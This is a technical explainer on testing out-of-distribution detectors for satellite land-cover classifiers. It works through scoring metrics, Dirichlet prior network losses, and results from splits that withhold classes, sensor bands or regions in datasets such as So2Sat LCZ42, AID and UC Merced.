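# Out-of-distribution test splits made by holding out classes, sensor bands and regions, and what they show about how hard detection is

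## What an out-of-distribution detector is tested on

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is a program that flags inputs unlike a machine-learning model's training data, so that people know when to distrust the model's output. Researchers test a detector by mixing familiar inputs with unfamiliar ones and measuring how well it separates the two. The result depends heavily on which unfamiliar inputs they choose. Satellite and aerial imagery is useful for studying that choice because researchers can withhold a type of land, a range of wavelengths or a part of the world from a single collection of images.

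A land-cover classifier is a neural network that takes a small square of imagery and outputs the type of ground in it. It needs a detector because it gives every image one of its known labels, even when none of them fits. *EuroSAT* (Helber, Bischke and colleagues, 2017) presents 27,000 satellite images in ten classes, such as forest, river, highway and pasture, and reports a network that classified 98.57% of its test images correctly. The dataset excludes images full of snow or ice, so a network trained on it would put a snowfield in one of the ten classes, and the label alone would give no sign of the error. *An Advanced Dirichlet Prior Network for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Remote Sensing* (Gawlikowski, Saha and colleagues, 2022) points out that unreliable predictions after an earthquake could send a rescue team to the wrong site.

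Most classifiers are built on the assumption that the data they receive in use follow the same distribution as the training data. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for detectors, calls this the closed-world assumption. In-distribution (ID) data are the kind the model learned to handle. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data are those that an evaluator has declared to be outside that kind, and the detector should flag them.

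### A score and a threshold

A detector adds an OOD score and a threshold without changing the classifier's answer. It flags images that score above the threshold and accepts the others as ID. Evaluators commonly set the threshold so that 95% of ID images pass, which requires no OOD data. Two simple scores recur in the literature. Both are post-hoc, meaning they are computed from an already trained model and need no OOD examples for training.

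Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed the maximum softmax probability. The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, z₁ to z_K, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The detector's OOD score is one minus the largest of these probabilities. The probabilities always sum to 1, so no share remains for "none of these". The exponential also exaggerates small differences. With three classes and outputs of 2, 1 and 1, the largest probability is 0.58; if the first output rises to 4, it is 0.91. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average top probability of 91%. The score was still useful, because a detector needs only the right ranking, even if the probabilities themselves are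 badly off. In about 90% of random pairs of a digit and a noise image, the digit had the higher top probability.

The other score measures distance. Just before its last layer, a network represents each image as a long list of numbers, its feature vector, and images that are alike to the network lie close together in this feature space. Kuan and Mueller (2022), in *Back to the Basics*, recommended scoring a new image by its average distance to the k nearest training images:

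score = (d₁ + … + d_k) / k

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) describes a variant that scales all vectors to the same length and uses only the distance to the k-th neighbour.

Kuan and Mueller favor distance because, they argue, softmax confidence mostly reflects how close an image lies to the boundary between two known classes. An image that is half orchard and half pasture gets a low top probability even if the training data contain plenty of both. An image of a snowfield may get a high top probability because it falls well inside one class's region, even though it is far from every training image. The average distance would flag the snowfield, provided the network's features capture what makes it unusual.

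### AUROC and FPR95 by hand

Suppose a detector gives these OOD scores to ten images:

| Images | Scores |
|---|---|
| Five ID | 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.45 |
| Five OOD | 0.15, 0.30, 0.40, 0.60, 0.80 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher OOD score than a random ID input. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The five OOD images and five ID images here form 25 pairs. The OOD image at 0.15 scores higher than three ID images, those at 0.30 and 0.40 score higher than four each, and those at 0.60 and 0.80 score higher than all five. The OOD image therefore scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.84.

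FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as ID when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. Accepting four of the five ID images would be only 80%, so the threshold must accept all five, which puts it just above 0.45. Three of the five OOD images score below that, so FPR95 is 0.60.

FPR95 is very sensitive to the few ID images that are hardest to distinguish from OOD images. If the ID image at 0.45 had scored 0.25 instead, AUROC would rise from 0.84 to 0.92, while FPR95 would drop from 0.60 to 0.20. *Nearest Neighbor Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Remote Sensing Scene Classification* (Dimitrić, Risojević and Simić, 2023) shows the same pattern in real results, using a network trained on 27 urban classes of aerial images, with 18 rural classes as OOD data. In one training variant, replacing maximum softmax probability with the average distance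 to the five nearest neighbours raised AUROC only from 0.92 to 0.96 but cut FPR95 from 0.54 to 0.20.

Papers differ on which group counts as "positive", so readers should check this before comparing FPR95 figures. Yang and colleagues and Dimitrić and colleagues treat ID images as positive, which gives the FPR95 defined above. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, the enlarged successor to the 2022 benchmark, treat OOD images as positive. FPR95 is then the share of ID images that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the OOD images. For the ten scores in the table, catching every OOD image means flagging all images that score 0.15 or higher, including two ID images, so FPR95 becomes 0.40. AUROC is 0.84 under either definition.

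### Semantic and covariate shift

Semantic shift occurs when an image shows a class absent from the training data. Covariate shift occurs when the classes stay the same but the input looks different because of another sensor, region or season. In *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications*, Li, Kang and colleagues (2025) illustrate the difference with self-driving cars. For a system trained on city streets, a kangaroo is an example of semantic shift, while familiar objects in different light or weather are examples of covariate shift.

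Researchers disagree on whether a detector should flag covariate shift. Zhang and colleagues argue that it should not, because a blurry photograph of a dog still shows a dog, and a good classifier should recognise it. *COOkeD* (2025) also treats such inputs as in-distribution. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues that a detector should flag them, because a network can become unreliable on familiar classes too. Gawlikowski and colleagues share that concern, and give as one example a model trained on European cities, where skyscrapers are rare, and then used on Asian ones.

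A recent experiment offers some evidence for both sides. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, trained classifiers on one aerial dataset and tested them on images of the same classes from another, all of which they counted as OOD. The accuracy of their smallest network fell from 98.2% to 84.4%, but a perfect detector would have rejected all the OOD images, including the 84.4% that the network classified correctly. The softmax score was far from perfect, with an AUROC of 0.724. Withheld bands and regions also produce covariate shift, so anyone who agrees with Zhang and colleagues would count most such images as ID.

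### Near and far

Near-OOD data come from the same domain as the ID data, such as an unseen land-use class in the same satellite dataset. Far-OOD data come from a visibly different domain, such as food photographs given to a satellite-image classifier. Evaluators assign these labels, and different authors set the boundary between near and far differently.

Yang and colleagues call an OOD set near if it differs from the ID data only in its semantics, and far if it also looks obviously different. Applying this rule still takes judgement. They count pictures of clothing as near-OOD when the ID data are handwritten digits, because the two datasets have similar background styles, but as far-OOD when the ID data are colour photographs of objects.

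In *Distribution Shifts at Scale*, Ekim, Tadesse and colleagues (2024) use "near" and "far" more broadly for satellite data. They call a shift near if it occurs within one satellite source, whether the cause is a new place, a new season or a withheld class. Far shifts involve a different satellite platform, type of sensor or kind of imagery. One of their tests, which they classify as near, trains on western Europe and treats eastern Europe as OOD, with the same ten classes on both sides. Under Yang and colleagues' rule, this is not near-OOD because the semantics have not changed. A withheld band is hard to classify even under Ekim and colleagues' scheme, since the satellite is the same but the effect resembles a change of sensor.

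Zhang and colleagues add another criterion, the performance of existing detectors. They sort the OOD sets by content when the ID data are small photographs in 10 or 100 classes. ImageNet, a collection of web photographs, has 1,000 classes so diverse that similarity of meaning gives no clear line between near and far, so there they label the sets on which detectors perform worse as near. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still uses this division. It is a reasonable way to grade a benchmark, but it cannot show that near-OOD data are harder to detect, because the sets were labeled near for being harder. Testing that claim requires dividing the sets before running the detectors.

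### Bands and datasets

An ordinary digital photograph has three channels: red, green and blue. A multispectral sensor records more channels, each holding one range of wavelengths, called a band. Some bands are in the infrared, which people cannot see. Much of the imagery in OOD tests comes from Sentinel-2, a European satellite mission that photographs almost all of the Earth's land about every five days. According to the European Space Agency (ESA), its instrument samples 13 bands: four at a resolution of 10 metres, six at 20 metres and three at 60 metres. At 10 metres, each pixel covers a 10-metre square of ground, so a house fills about one pixel and a car is too small to see.

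Five datasets recur in the experiments:

| Dataset | Imagery | Classes | Labelled images | What an evaluator can withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| So2Sat LCZ42 | Sentinel-2, 10 bands, 32 by 32 pixels | 17 local climate zones | 400,673 | Classes, bands, regions |
| EuroSAT | Sentinel-2, 13 bands, 64 by 64 pixels | 10 land-use and land-cover types | 27,000 | Classes, bands, regions |
| AID | Google Earth, colour, 600 by 600 pixels | 30 scene types | 200 to 400 per class | Classes, colour channels |
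| UC Merced | Aircraft, colour, 256 by 256 pixels | 21 land-use types | 100 per class | Classes, colour channels |
| NWPU-RESISC45 | Aerial views, colour, 256 by 256 pixels | 45 scene types | 31,500 | Classes, colour channels |

The images in *So2Sat LCZ42* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2019) come from 42 large cities and 10 smaller areas, spread across every inhabited continent, and each patch has a matching radar image. Its classes are local climate zones, which are types of neighbourhood or landscape that climate researchers define by physical properties such as building height and plant cover. Ten of the zones are built, such as "compact high-rise", and seven are natural, such as "dense trees" or "water". Some are very hard to tell apart. Compact high-rise and compact mid-rise differ mainly in whether the buildings exceed 25 metres, and a patch is only 320 metres across. When ten experts relabelled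 a sample with the help of detailed aerial views, the average confidence in a class was about 85%. A zone withheld from training may therefore closely resemble one that remains in the training set.

### Why evaluators withhold part of a dataset

An ideal test would use the images that will later confuse the classifier, but nobody can collect those in advance. Gawlikowski and colleagues expect OOD data in remote sensing to take many unforeseeable forms. They study Dirichlet prior networks, which are trained on OOD examples, but accept that such examples can cover only a small part of the possible OOD data. Dimitrić and colleagues consider a representative OOD training set very hard to gather, and Ekim and colleagues call it impractical to obtain labelled in-distribution and OOD data in real deployments.

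Evaluators therefore need a stand-in. A second dataset is the easy choice, but it usually also differs in camera, resolution and the places it covers. Almansour and Tonguz acknowledge that their cross-dataset test combines several sources of variation without isolating any of them. Withholding part of one dataset gives the evaluator more control. A withheld class can come from the same satellite and cities as the remaining classes, at the same resolution, and the existing labels identify which images the detector should flag.

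## Three roles for the data: in-distribution, training OOD and test OOD

Withholding one part of a dataset is enough to test a detector that never learns from OOD examples. A detector that does learn from them needs two withheld parts for a fair test, one for training and one for testing. If it trains on lakes as its OOD examples and is then tested on more lakes, a high score shows only that it can recognise lakes. In use, it will also have to flag kinds of input that were not in its training data.

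### Splitting one dataset three ways

In their 2022 study, Gawlikowski and colleagues divided each dataset into three groups with no classes, bands or regions in common, depending on the type of split. The ID group supplies the classes that the network learns. The training OOD set supplies examples that the network learns to treat as unfamiliar, regardless of what they show. The test OOD set is held back until the end, when the detector has to distinguish images in this set from held-out ID images. For a split by band, the evaluator separates every image into single-band images, so the same places appear in all three groups.

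Three groups can fill three roles in six ways. If the groups were Europe, Africa and Asia, the assignments would be:

| ID data | Training OOD set | Test OOD set |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | Africa | Asia |
| Europe | Asia | Africa |
| Africa | Europe | Asia |
| Africa | Asia | Europe |
| Asia | Europe | Africa |
| Asia | Africa | Europe |

Some assignments may be unusable. Gawlikowski and colleagues divided So2Sat LCZ42 into urban zones, vegetation and water, and ran four of the six possible assignments. The other two would have used water as the ID data, but water is a single class, so the network would have had nothing to classify.

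Any two rows of the table differ in at least two roles, so nobody can attribute a difference in score to just one of them. To measure the effect of the training OOD set alone, an evaluator needs a fourth group to replace it while the ID data and the test OOD set stay the same.

### Why a Dirichlet prior network needs OOD examples

The detector in the 2022 study is a Dirichlet prior network (DPN), a type of classifier that Malinin and Gales introduced in 2018. Any network with a softmax output can serve as one. What changes is the training and the reading of the logits, the numbers z₁ to z_K that the last layer produces before the softmax. A DPN turns each logit into a concentration, and the concentrations add up to the precision:

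α_c = exp(z_c)

α₀ = α₁ + … + α_K

The concentrations define a Dirichlet distribution, which assigns a probability density to every possible list of class probabilities μ₁ to μ_K:

Dir(μ | α) = Γ(α₀) / (Γ(α₁) × … × Γ(α_K)) × μ₁^(α₁ − 1) × … × μ_K^(α_K − 1)

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial beyond whole numbers, and the fraction scales the total probability to 1. The average probability of class c under this distribution is α_c / α₀, which equals the ordinary softmax probability. A DPN therefore classifies images in the same way as an ordinary softmax network, but its precision provides extra information.

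With three classes, the possible lists of probabilities form a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one class. A high concentration for one class gives the density a sharp peak near that class's corner. High, equal concentrations put the peak in the middle, which is the right output for an ID image that fits several classes. If all concentrations are below 1, the exponents in the formula are negative and the density gathers at the corners, so the output doesn't single out any class.

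A network cannot learn to use precision this way from ID data alone. Adding the same constant to every logit multiplies the precision but leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. For example, logits of (3, 3, 3) and (−3, −3, −3) both give each class a probability of one third, but the precision is 60.3 for the first and 0.15 for the second. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, depends only on the probabilities, so it is the same in both cases. The training OOD set supplies images for which low precision is the correct output.

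The original DPN was trained to produce a flat distribution over the whole triangle for OOD images. Nandy, Hsu and Lee found in 2020 that ambiguous ID images could produce flat distributions too, which made them hard to distinguish from OOD images. Gawlikowski and colleagues expected this to happen often in remote sensing, where many classes resemble each other. They adapted the remedy of Nandy and colleagues, which trains the network to concentrate the distribution at the corners for OOD images, and called the result DPN-RS.

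### The DPN-RS losses, with numbers

The method adds a term to the training loss that rises and falls with the logits but stays between 0 and 1:

α₀′ = (sigmoid(z₁) + … + sigmoid(z_K)) / K, where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

ID images and OOD images then have different losses:

L_in = −log p(y | x) − λ_in α₀′

L_out = H(U, p) − λ_out α₀′

L = L_in + γ L_out

Training lowers the average of L over the training images. In L_in, p(y | x) is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. In L_out, H(U, p) is the cross-entropy between a uniform distribution and the network's probabilities. It equals the average of −log p_c over the classes, where p_c is the probability assigned to class c, and is smallest when all classes are equally probable.

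After preliminary experiments, Gawlikowski and colleagues set λ_in = 0.5, λ_out = 1/K − 0.5 and γ = 1, where K is the number of classes. This makes λ_out −0.167 for three classes and −0.4 for the ten urban zones of So2Sat LCZ42. Because λ_in is positive and λ_out is negative, the losses are lower when logits are high on ID images and low on OOD images. They filled half of each training batch with ID images and half with OOD images.

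The table gives both losses for three possible outputs of a three-class network, using natural logarithms. For the ID loss, the correct class is the one with the leftmost logit.

| Logits | Precision α₀ | Largest probability | α₀′ | Loss if the image is ID | Loss if the image is OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 0 | 58.3 | 0.94 | 0.74 | −0.30 | 2.52 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 60.3 | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.62 | 1.26 |
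| −3, −3, −3 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.05 | 1.07 | 1.11 |

For example, if an ID image has logits of 4, 1 and 0, its correct class has a probability of 0.936, so −log p is 0.066, and subtracting 0.5 × 0.738 gives a loss of −0.30. For an OOD image with logits of −3, −3 and −3, the cross-entropy is log 3, or 1.099, and adding the extra term, 0.167 × 0.047, gives a loss of 1.11. If the network had given that OOD image the confident output of 4, 1 and 0, the loss would have been more than twice as high.

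The other two outputs have identical probabilities, so only the added term separates them. For an ambiguous ID image, the loss is lower with high logits (0.62 against 1.07), and for an OOD image it is lower with low logits (1.11 against 1.26). Maximum softmax probability would still give both outputs the same score, while low precision flags only the OOD image.

Mutual information gives a similar signal. It is the entropy, or spread, of the average list of probabilities minus the average entropy of the individual lists in the Dirichlet distribution. When those lists differ widely, mutual information is high. It is 0.02 for logits of 3, 3 and 3, and 0.96 for logits of −3, −3 and −3.

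### The 2021 satellite tests

A workshop paper by the same group had already tried these losses on So2Sat LCZ42. Gawlikowski, Kruspe and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Satellite Image Classification*, trained a small convolutional network for 200 epochs, or passes through the training data, in three cases:

| Case | ID data | Training OOD set | Test OOD set |
|---|---|---|---|
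| 1 | Urban zones | Non-urban zones other than water | Water |
| 2 | Red band, all zones | Green band | Blue band |
| 3 | Urban and vegetation zones | Rock and pavement | Water |

Their baseline was a binary classifier trained only to separate the ID data from the training OOD set. They tested both networks on images from the regions used in training and from new regions. The AUROC figures below are means and standard deviations over five runs.

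| Case and score | DPN, seen regions | DPN, unseen regions | Binary classifier, seen regions | Binary classifier, unseen regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, maximum probability | 0.987 ± 0.004 | 0.955 ± 0.016 | 0.919 ± 0.018 | 0.907 ± 0.011 |
| 1, mutual information | 0.992 ± 0.003 | 0.963 ± 0.006 | – | – |
| 1, precision | 0.992 ± 0.003 | 0.963 ± 0.005 | – | – |
| 2, maximum probability | 0.879 ± 0.025 | 0.740 ± 0.036 | 0.738 ± 0.046 | 0.603 ± 0.045 |
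| 2, mutual information | 0.939 ± 0.011 | 0.818 ± 0.017 | – | – |
| 2, precision | 0.950 ± 0.009 | 0.852 ± 0.019 | – | – |
| 3, maximum probability | 0.923 ± 0.029 | 0.832 ± 0.035 | 0.864 ± 0.049 | 0.537 ± 0.099 |
| 3, mutual information | 0.956 ± 0.028 | 0.870 ± 0.012 | – | – |
| 3, precision | 0.955 ± 0.028 | 0.869 ± 0.012 | – | – |

Precision helped most with the bands, where it beat maximum probability by 0.11 on unseen regions. The binary classifier did worst in case 3. On familiar regions it separated water from the ID data fairly well, but on unseen regions it was close to chance, and its results varied widely between runs. Its training did not require it to reject a third kind of image. The unseen regions also added a geographic shift to the missing class or band, so those columns do not measure either shift alone.

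Water is the test OOD set in both case 1 and case 3, but the DPN's AUROC by precision on unseen regions is 0.963 in case 1 and 0.869 in case 3. Gawlikowski and colleagues concluded that excluding single classes, as in case 3, is much harder, but water was also the only test class in case 1. Case 3 added vegetation to the ID data and reduced the training OOD set to rock and pavement. Water may be harder to detect as OOD when the ID data includes natural landscapes, or rock and pavement may be too narrow a sample of OOD data. A run with urban zones as ID data, rock and pavement as the training OOD set and water as the test OOD set would have separated the two explanations.

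The 2022 study removed the geographic complication. For splits by class and band, Gawlikowski and colleagues used only the regions in the dataset's original training part and divided those images 70 to 30 into training and test data. They reported means and standard deviations over seven runs and compared DPN-RS with four other methods:

- DPN+ uses the same kind of loss with a positive λ_out, which rewards high logits on OOD images.
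- Two older DPNs match the predicted Dirichlet distribution to a target distribution, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of the difference between distributions) in its forward or reverse form. Their users have to choose the target concentrations in advance.
- An evidential neural network (ENN) also reads its output as a Dirichlet distribution, but it needs no training OOD set.

All five methods were tested on splits that held out classes, sensor bands or regions, and the DPN-based methods generally outperformed the ENN. That advantage depends on having suitable OOD examples for training.

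### How far training OOD examples carry over

Gawlikowski and colleagues state that a trained DPN can handle OOD data with a completely different distribution from its training OOD set. The idea has a precedent in outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) proposed in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*. For a classifier, its loss is

−log p(y | x) + λ H(U, p)

where the left term applies to ID images and the right term to OOD images. DPN-RS without its α₀′ terms would have the same loss, with γ in place of λ. Hendrycks and colleagues removed images from the training OOD sets where these overlapped with test data, and they chose λ on separate validation sets.

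The outlier exposure experiments used a large, varied collection of web images as training OOD data for classifiers of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small colour photographs with 10 and 100 classes. Outlier exposure raised the average AUROC of the softmax score from 0.893 to 0.978 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.731 to 0.879 on CIFAR-100. The training OOD data did not have to resemble the test OOD data. For example, a house-number classifier became better at flagging emojis after training with natural images as OOD data.

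The variety of the training OOD data mattered more than the quantity. When Hendrycks and colleagues used CIFAR-100 classes as training OOD data for a CIFAR-10 classifier, ten classes gave an average area under the precision–recall curve (higher is better) of 78.5%, thirty gave 85.1%, and fifty gave 85.3%. Noisy copies of ID images did not help, because the classifier quickly learned to detect the noise itself. The need for variety is a drawback of the three-way split, since a dataset with 17 or 30 classes cannot spare many for training OOD data.

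More recent experiments have given mixed results on how well training OOD data carry over to test OOD data. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an extra "OOD" class. The network detected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but missed hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. They also found that outlier exposure improved detection on most of their semantic-shift tests, but not on handwritten digits, and reduced accuracy on covariate-shifted images by more than 10%. That is a serious drawback if the classifier has to keep working on a new sensor or region.

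*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (Shah, 2026) reports that an extra OOD class worked almost perfectly. The ID data were photographs of apple leaves in five classes, four of them diseases. The training OOD set had 1,600 images from ImageNet-O, a collection of photographs that fool classifiers trained on ImageNet. The test OOD sets came from three other collections.

| Detector | Training OOD set | AUROC, cars | AUROC, textures | AUROC, flowers |
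|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | None | 0.482 | 0.775 | 0.415 |
| Energy score | None | 0.516 | 0.777 | 0.404 |
| Outlier exposure | ImageNet-O | 0.873 | 0.933 | 0.826 |
| Energy fine-tuning | ImageNet-O | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.952 |
| Extra OOD class | ImageNet-O | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

In its basic form, the energy score is −log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)). This is minus the logarithm of a DPN's precision, so the two rank images identically and Shah's results are relevant to DPNs too. Without OOD examples, energy was about as poor as softmax confidence, but after fine-tuning with them it was good on all three test sets.

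The near-perfect scores are probably due largely to the choice of data. A network can do well on Shah's test by learning what this one collection of leaf photographs looks like and rejecting everything else. Li and colleagues took all their images from CIFAR-100, so the network had to rely on what the images showed. A test that withholds land-use classes from one satellite dataset is much closer to Li and colleagues' experiment than to Shah's.

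Using one source for ID and training OOD data can also make methods hard to rank. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) used 100 ImageNet classes as ID data and 800 others as training OOD data. Its modified form of outlier exposure improved FPR95 from 0.692 to 0.636 but worsened AUROC from 0.858 to 0.808.

Overlap between training and test OOD data is another risk. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) used a language model to generate a list of 90 kinds of object as training OOD examples, without reference to the test sets, and 20 of them also appeared in those sets. Removing the 20 lowered performance somewhat, which the paper attributes to the loss of variety. *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) has a stricter rule,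 which requires one of the two OOD sets to be near and the other far.

Some methods generate artificial OOD examples instead of collecting a training OOD set. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (Karzanov and Detyniecki, 2026) finds directions in which the feature vectors of ID images vary little. It places artificial points along these directions, far enough from the centre of the data to be stranger than 95% of real calibration images but no stranger than 99%. Points in this range are hard, but not impossible, to distinguish from real data. On four tests with OOD data from the same domain, such as unseen dog breeds, the method raised average AUROC from 0.846 to 0.935. Artificial examples can also make detection worse. On one of the four tests, which used images of defective industrial objects, an older synthesis method lowered AUROC from 0.949 to 0.804.

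### Tuning as a hidden use of OOD data

A post-hoc detector needs no OOD data to compute its score, but it often has settings to choose, such as the number of neighbours k in a distance score. Evaluators commonly try several values on a set of OOD images and keep the best. Those images serve much like a training OOD set, even though the network never trains on them.

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, showed that tuning and testing on the same kind of OOD data is misleading. They fitted each detector to separate an ID dataset from one OOD dataset, then tested it on a third dataset. They compared results on 46 pairs of datasets with results on 308 triplets, using equal numbers of ID and OOD images, so guessing would be right half the time. A binary classifier was almost perfect on pairs but averaged only 68% accuracy on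 triplets, where even the best method averaged below 80%. Detectors with more freedom to adapt to the OOD data tended to lose the most accuracy.

According to *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, some earlier studies tuned settings directly on test samples. Its own protocol tunes on OOD images whose classes do not occur in the test OOD set. The choice of tuning set still matters even when the classes are separate. In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) tuned the same detectors on different OOD sets and found that the scores varied enough to change the detectors' ranking.

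Mondal and colleagues propose creating OOD data for tuning by withholding classes from the ID training data. They choose some classes at random, train a copy of the network on the rest, and treat the withheld classes as OOD. They repeat this with other random choices, pick the settings that work best on average, and apply them to the original network, which has learned every class. The method needs no outside data, but it requires training many extra networks.

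They compared tuning on withheld classes with tuning on random noise. For a detector with seven settings on CIFAR-100, AUROC against handwritten digits was 0.518 after tuning on noise and 0.787 after tuning on withheld classes. The choice of tuning data can matter almost as much when there is only one setting to tune. With an ImageNet classifier and photographs of plants as the test OOD set, the nearest-neighbour score had an AUROC of 0.638 when they chose k on noise and 0.860 when they chose it on withheld classes.

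The tuning set can also affect the comparison between near-OOD and far-OOD data. For ImageNet, the OpenOOD benchmark tunes detectors on part of OpenImage-O, a photograph collection that also supplies one of its far-OOD test sets. Mondal and colleagues tuned five detectors this way and also on withheld classes. Tuning on withheld classes gave a higher near-OOD AUROC for four of the five and a lower far-OOD AUROC for all five. For the detector with seven settings, the gap between far-OOD and near-OOD AUROC was 18 percentage points with the benchmark's tuning and 14 with withheld classes, though the network and the test images were the same.

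## Holding out classes

The choice of withheld classes can affect the score more than the choice of detector. On the same dataset, a detector may reach a perfect AUROC when one class is withheld and score close to chance when another is. Evaluators choose the classes by hand, at random or in rotation, and the scores measure different things depending on the method.

### Ways to choose the classes

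Evaluators who choose the held-out classes by hand usually follow a theme, such as natural scenes as ID data and built-up scenes as OOD data. The score then describes one situation that is easy to picture, such as a network for mapping countryside receiving images of towns, but it is a poor guide to other situations. A theme also tends to keep similar classes together, so the detector rarely has to separate classes as close as dense and sparse housing.

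Random draws scatter similar classes across the groups, so dense housing may end up in the ID data and medium-density housing in the test OOD set. The average over several draws estimates the score for a typical set of unknown classes from that dataset, and the spread shows how much the score depends on the draw. Any study covers only a tiny fraction of the possible draws. For example, thirty classes can be assigned to the three groups, ten to each, in about 5.6 trillion ways.

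Leave-one-class-out testing withholds each class from training in turn, which gives a separate score for every class. The model still learns almost all the classes, so it stays close to the network people would use in practice. *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (2026) applies the method to brain–computer interfaces, which interpret signals from users who imagine movements. The withheld class represents a user who does something other than the trained tasks. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) withholds each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes in turn.

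Holding out each class in turn as the out-of-distribution (OOD) test set leaves no class for an OOD training set. A Dirichlet prior network trains on such a set, so it would need a second withheld class. A ten-class dataset then has 90 possible splits, one for each ordered pair of withheld classes, instead of ten.

### Handmade and random splits of aerial scenes

Gawlikowski and colleagues (2022) split the 30 classes of AID into three groups of ten and the 21 classes of UC Merced into three groups of seven. They made one split of each dataset by hand and five at random. The handmade splits used mostly natural scenes as in-distribution data and scenes of built-up areas for both out-of-distribution sets.

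The table gives the average AUROC of maximum probability for DPN-RS and for the evidential neural network (ENN), which needs no training OOD set.

| Split | AID, DPN-RS | AID, ENN | UC Merced, DPN-RS | UC Merced, ENN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handmade | 0.983 | 0.805 | 0.998 | 0.887 |
| Random 1 | 0.946 | 0.891 | 0.984 | 0.863 |
| Random 2 | 0.932 | 0.826 | 0.959 | 0.855 |
| Random 3 | 0.937 | 0.852 | 0.974 | 0.905 |
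| Random 4 | 0.949 | 0.885 | 0.992 | 0.910 |
| Random 5 | 0.979 | 0.914 | 0.954 | 0.904 |

All four DPN methods scored above 0.90 on every AID split. Gawlikowski and colleagues report scores of at least 0.95 on UC Merced. This holds for DPN-RS and DPN+ if one takes the best score for each split, but the two older DPNs dropped to 0.94 on random split 2.

The handmade split of AID gave DPN-RS its highest score and the ENN its lowest, probably because DPN-RS trained on OOD examples and the ENN did not. The training OOD set contained airports, industrial sites and dense housing, which are similar to the ports, railway stations and sparse housing in the test OOD set. A handmade split can therefore inflate the scores of methods that train on OOD examples if the training and test OOD sets share a theme.

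Random split 2 of UC Merced was the hardest for four of the five methods. Its ID data included dense and sparse housing, while its test OOD set included medium-density housing and mobile home parks. To score well, a detector had to flag neighbourhoods whose density fell between the two housing densities in the ID data. Such images count as OOD in this split, though few users would call them unfamiliar.

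### Urban zones, vegetation and water

For So2Sat LCZ42, Gawlikowski and colleagues used only the handmade groups of urban zones, vegetation and water. Their vegetation group also includes bare rock, pavement, soil and sand. The table shows AUROC for the four assignments they ran and DPN-RS's classification accuracy on ID images.

| ID data | Training OOD set | Test OOD set | DPN-RS, maximum probability | DPN-RS, precision | ENN, maximum probability | DPN-RS accuracy |
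|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban | Vegetation | Water | 0.982 | 0.992 | 0.730 | 88.6% |
| Urban | Water | Vegetation | 0.755 | 0.878 | 0.585 | 89.1% |
| Vegetation | Urban | Water | 0.903 | 0.862 | 0.824 | 97.2% |
| Vegetation | Water | Urban | 0.900 | 0.941 | 0.863 | 95.9% |

DPN-RS did best in all four settings, with top AUROCs between 0.88 and 0.99. These figures use the best of four scoring methods for each setting, which nobody could pick without seeing the test results. The lowest AUROC is 0.86 with precision alone and 0.76 with maximum probability alone.

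Gawlikowski and colleagues attribute the lower scores on this dataset to its low resolution and similar classes. Both probably matter, but they cannot explain the differences within the table, where the resolution and the classes stay the same. Similar classes should hurt detection most when the split separates them, but the easily confused zones, such as compact high-rise and compact mid-rise, are together in the urban group. They make classification harder, yet the setting with the lowest classification accuracy had the highest AUROC. Repeating the test on AID images reduced to 10-metre resolution would show how much resolution alone matters.

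With urban ID data, swapping the roles of vegetation and water lowered DPN-RS's precision-based AUROC from 0.992 to 0.878. The swap changes both the OOD training set and the OOD test set, but only the test set affects the ENN. The ENN's AUROC also fell, from 0.730 to 0.585, which suggests that vegetation is harder than water to distinguish from urban zones. One of those zones is "sparsely built", where plants probably cover much of the ground.

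Water is not always an easy test set. When the ID data was vegetation, the ENN detected water slightly less well than urban zones. The 2021 results of Gawlikowski and colleagues show the same pattern, though less clearly.

The choice of method mattered far more here than on the aerial scenes. The older DPN, based on the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence, had an AUROC of 0.31, well below chance, when it was trained with water as the out-of-distribution data, tested on vegetation and scored by precision. It usually rated vegetation as more familiar than the urban zones it had learned.

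### Rotating through EuroSAT with TARDIS

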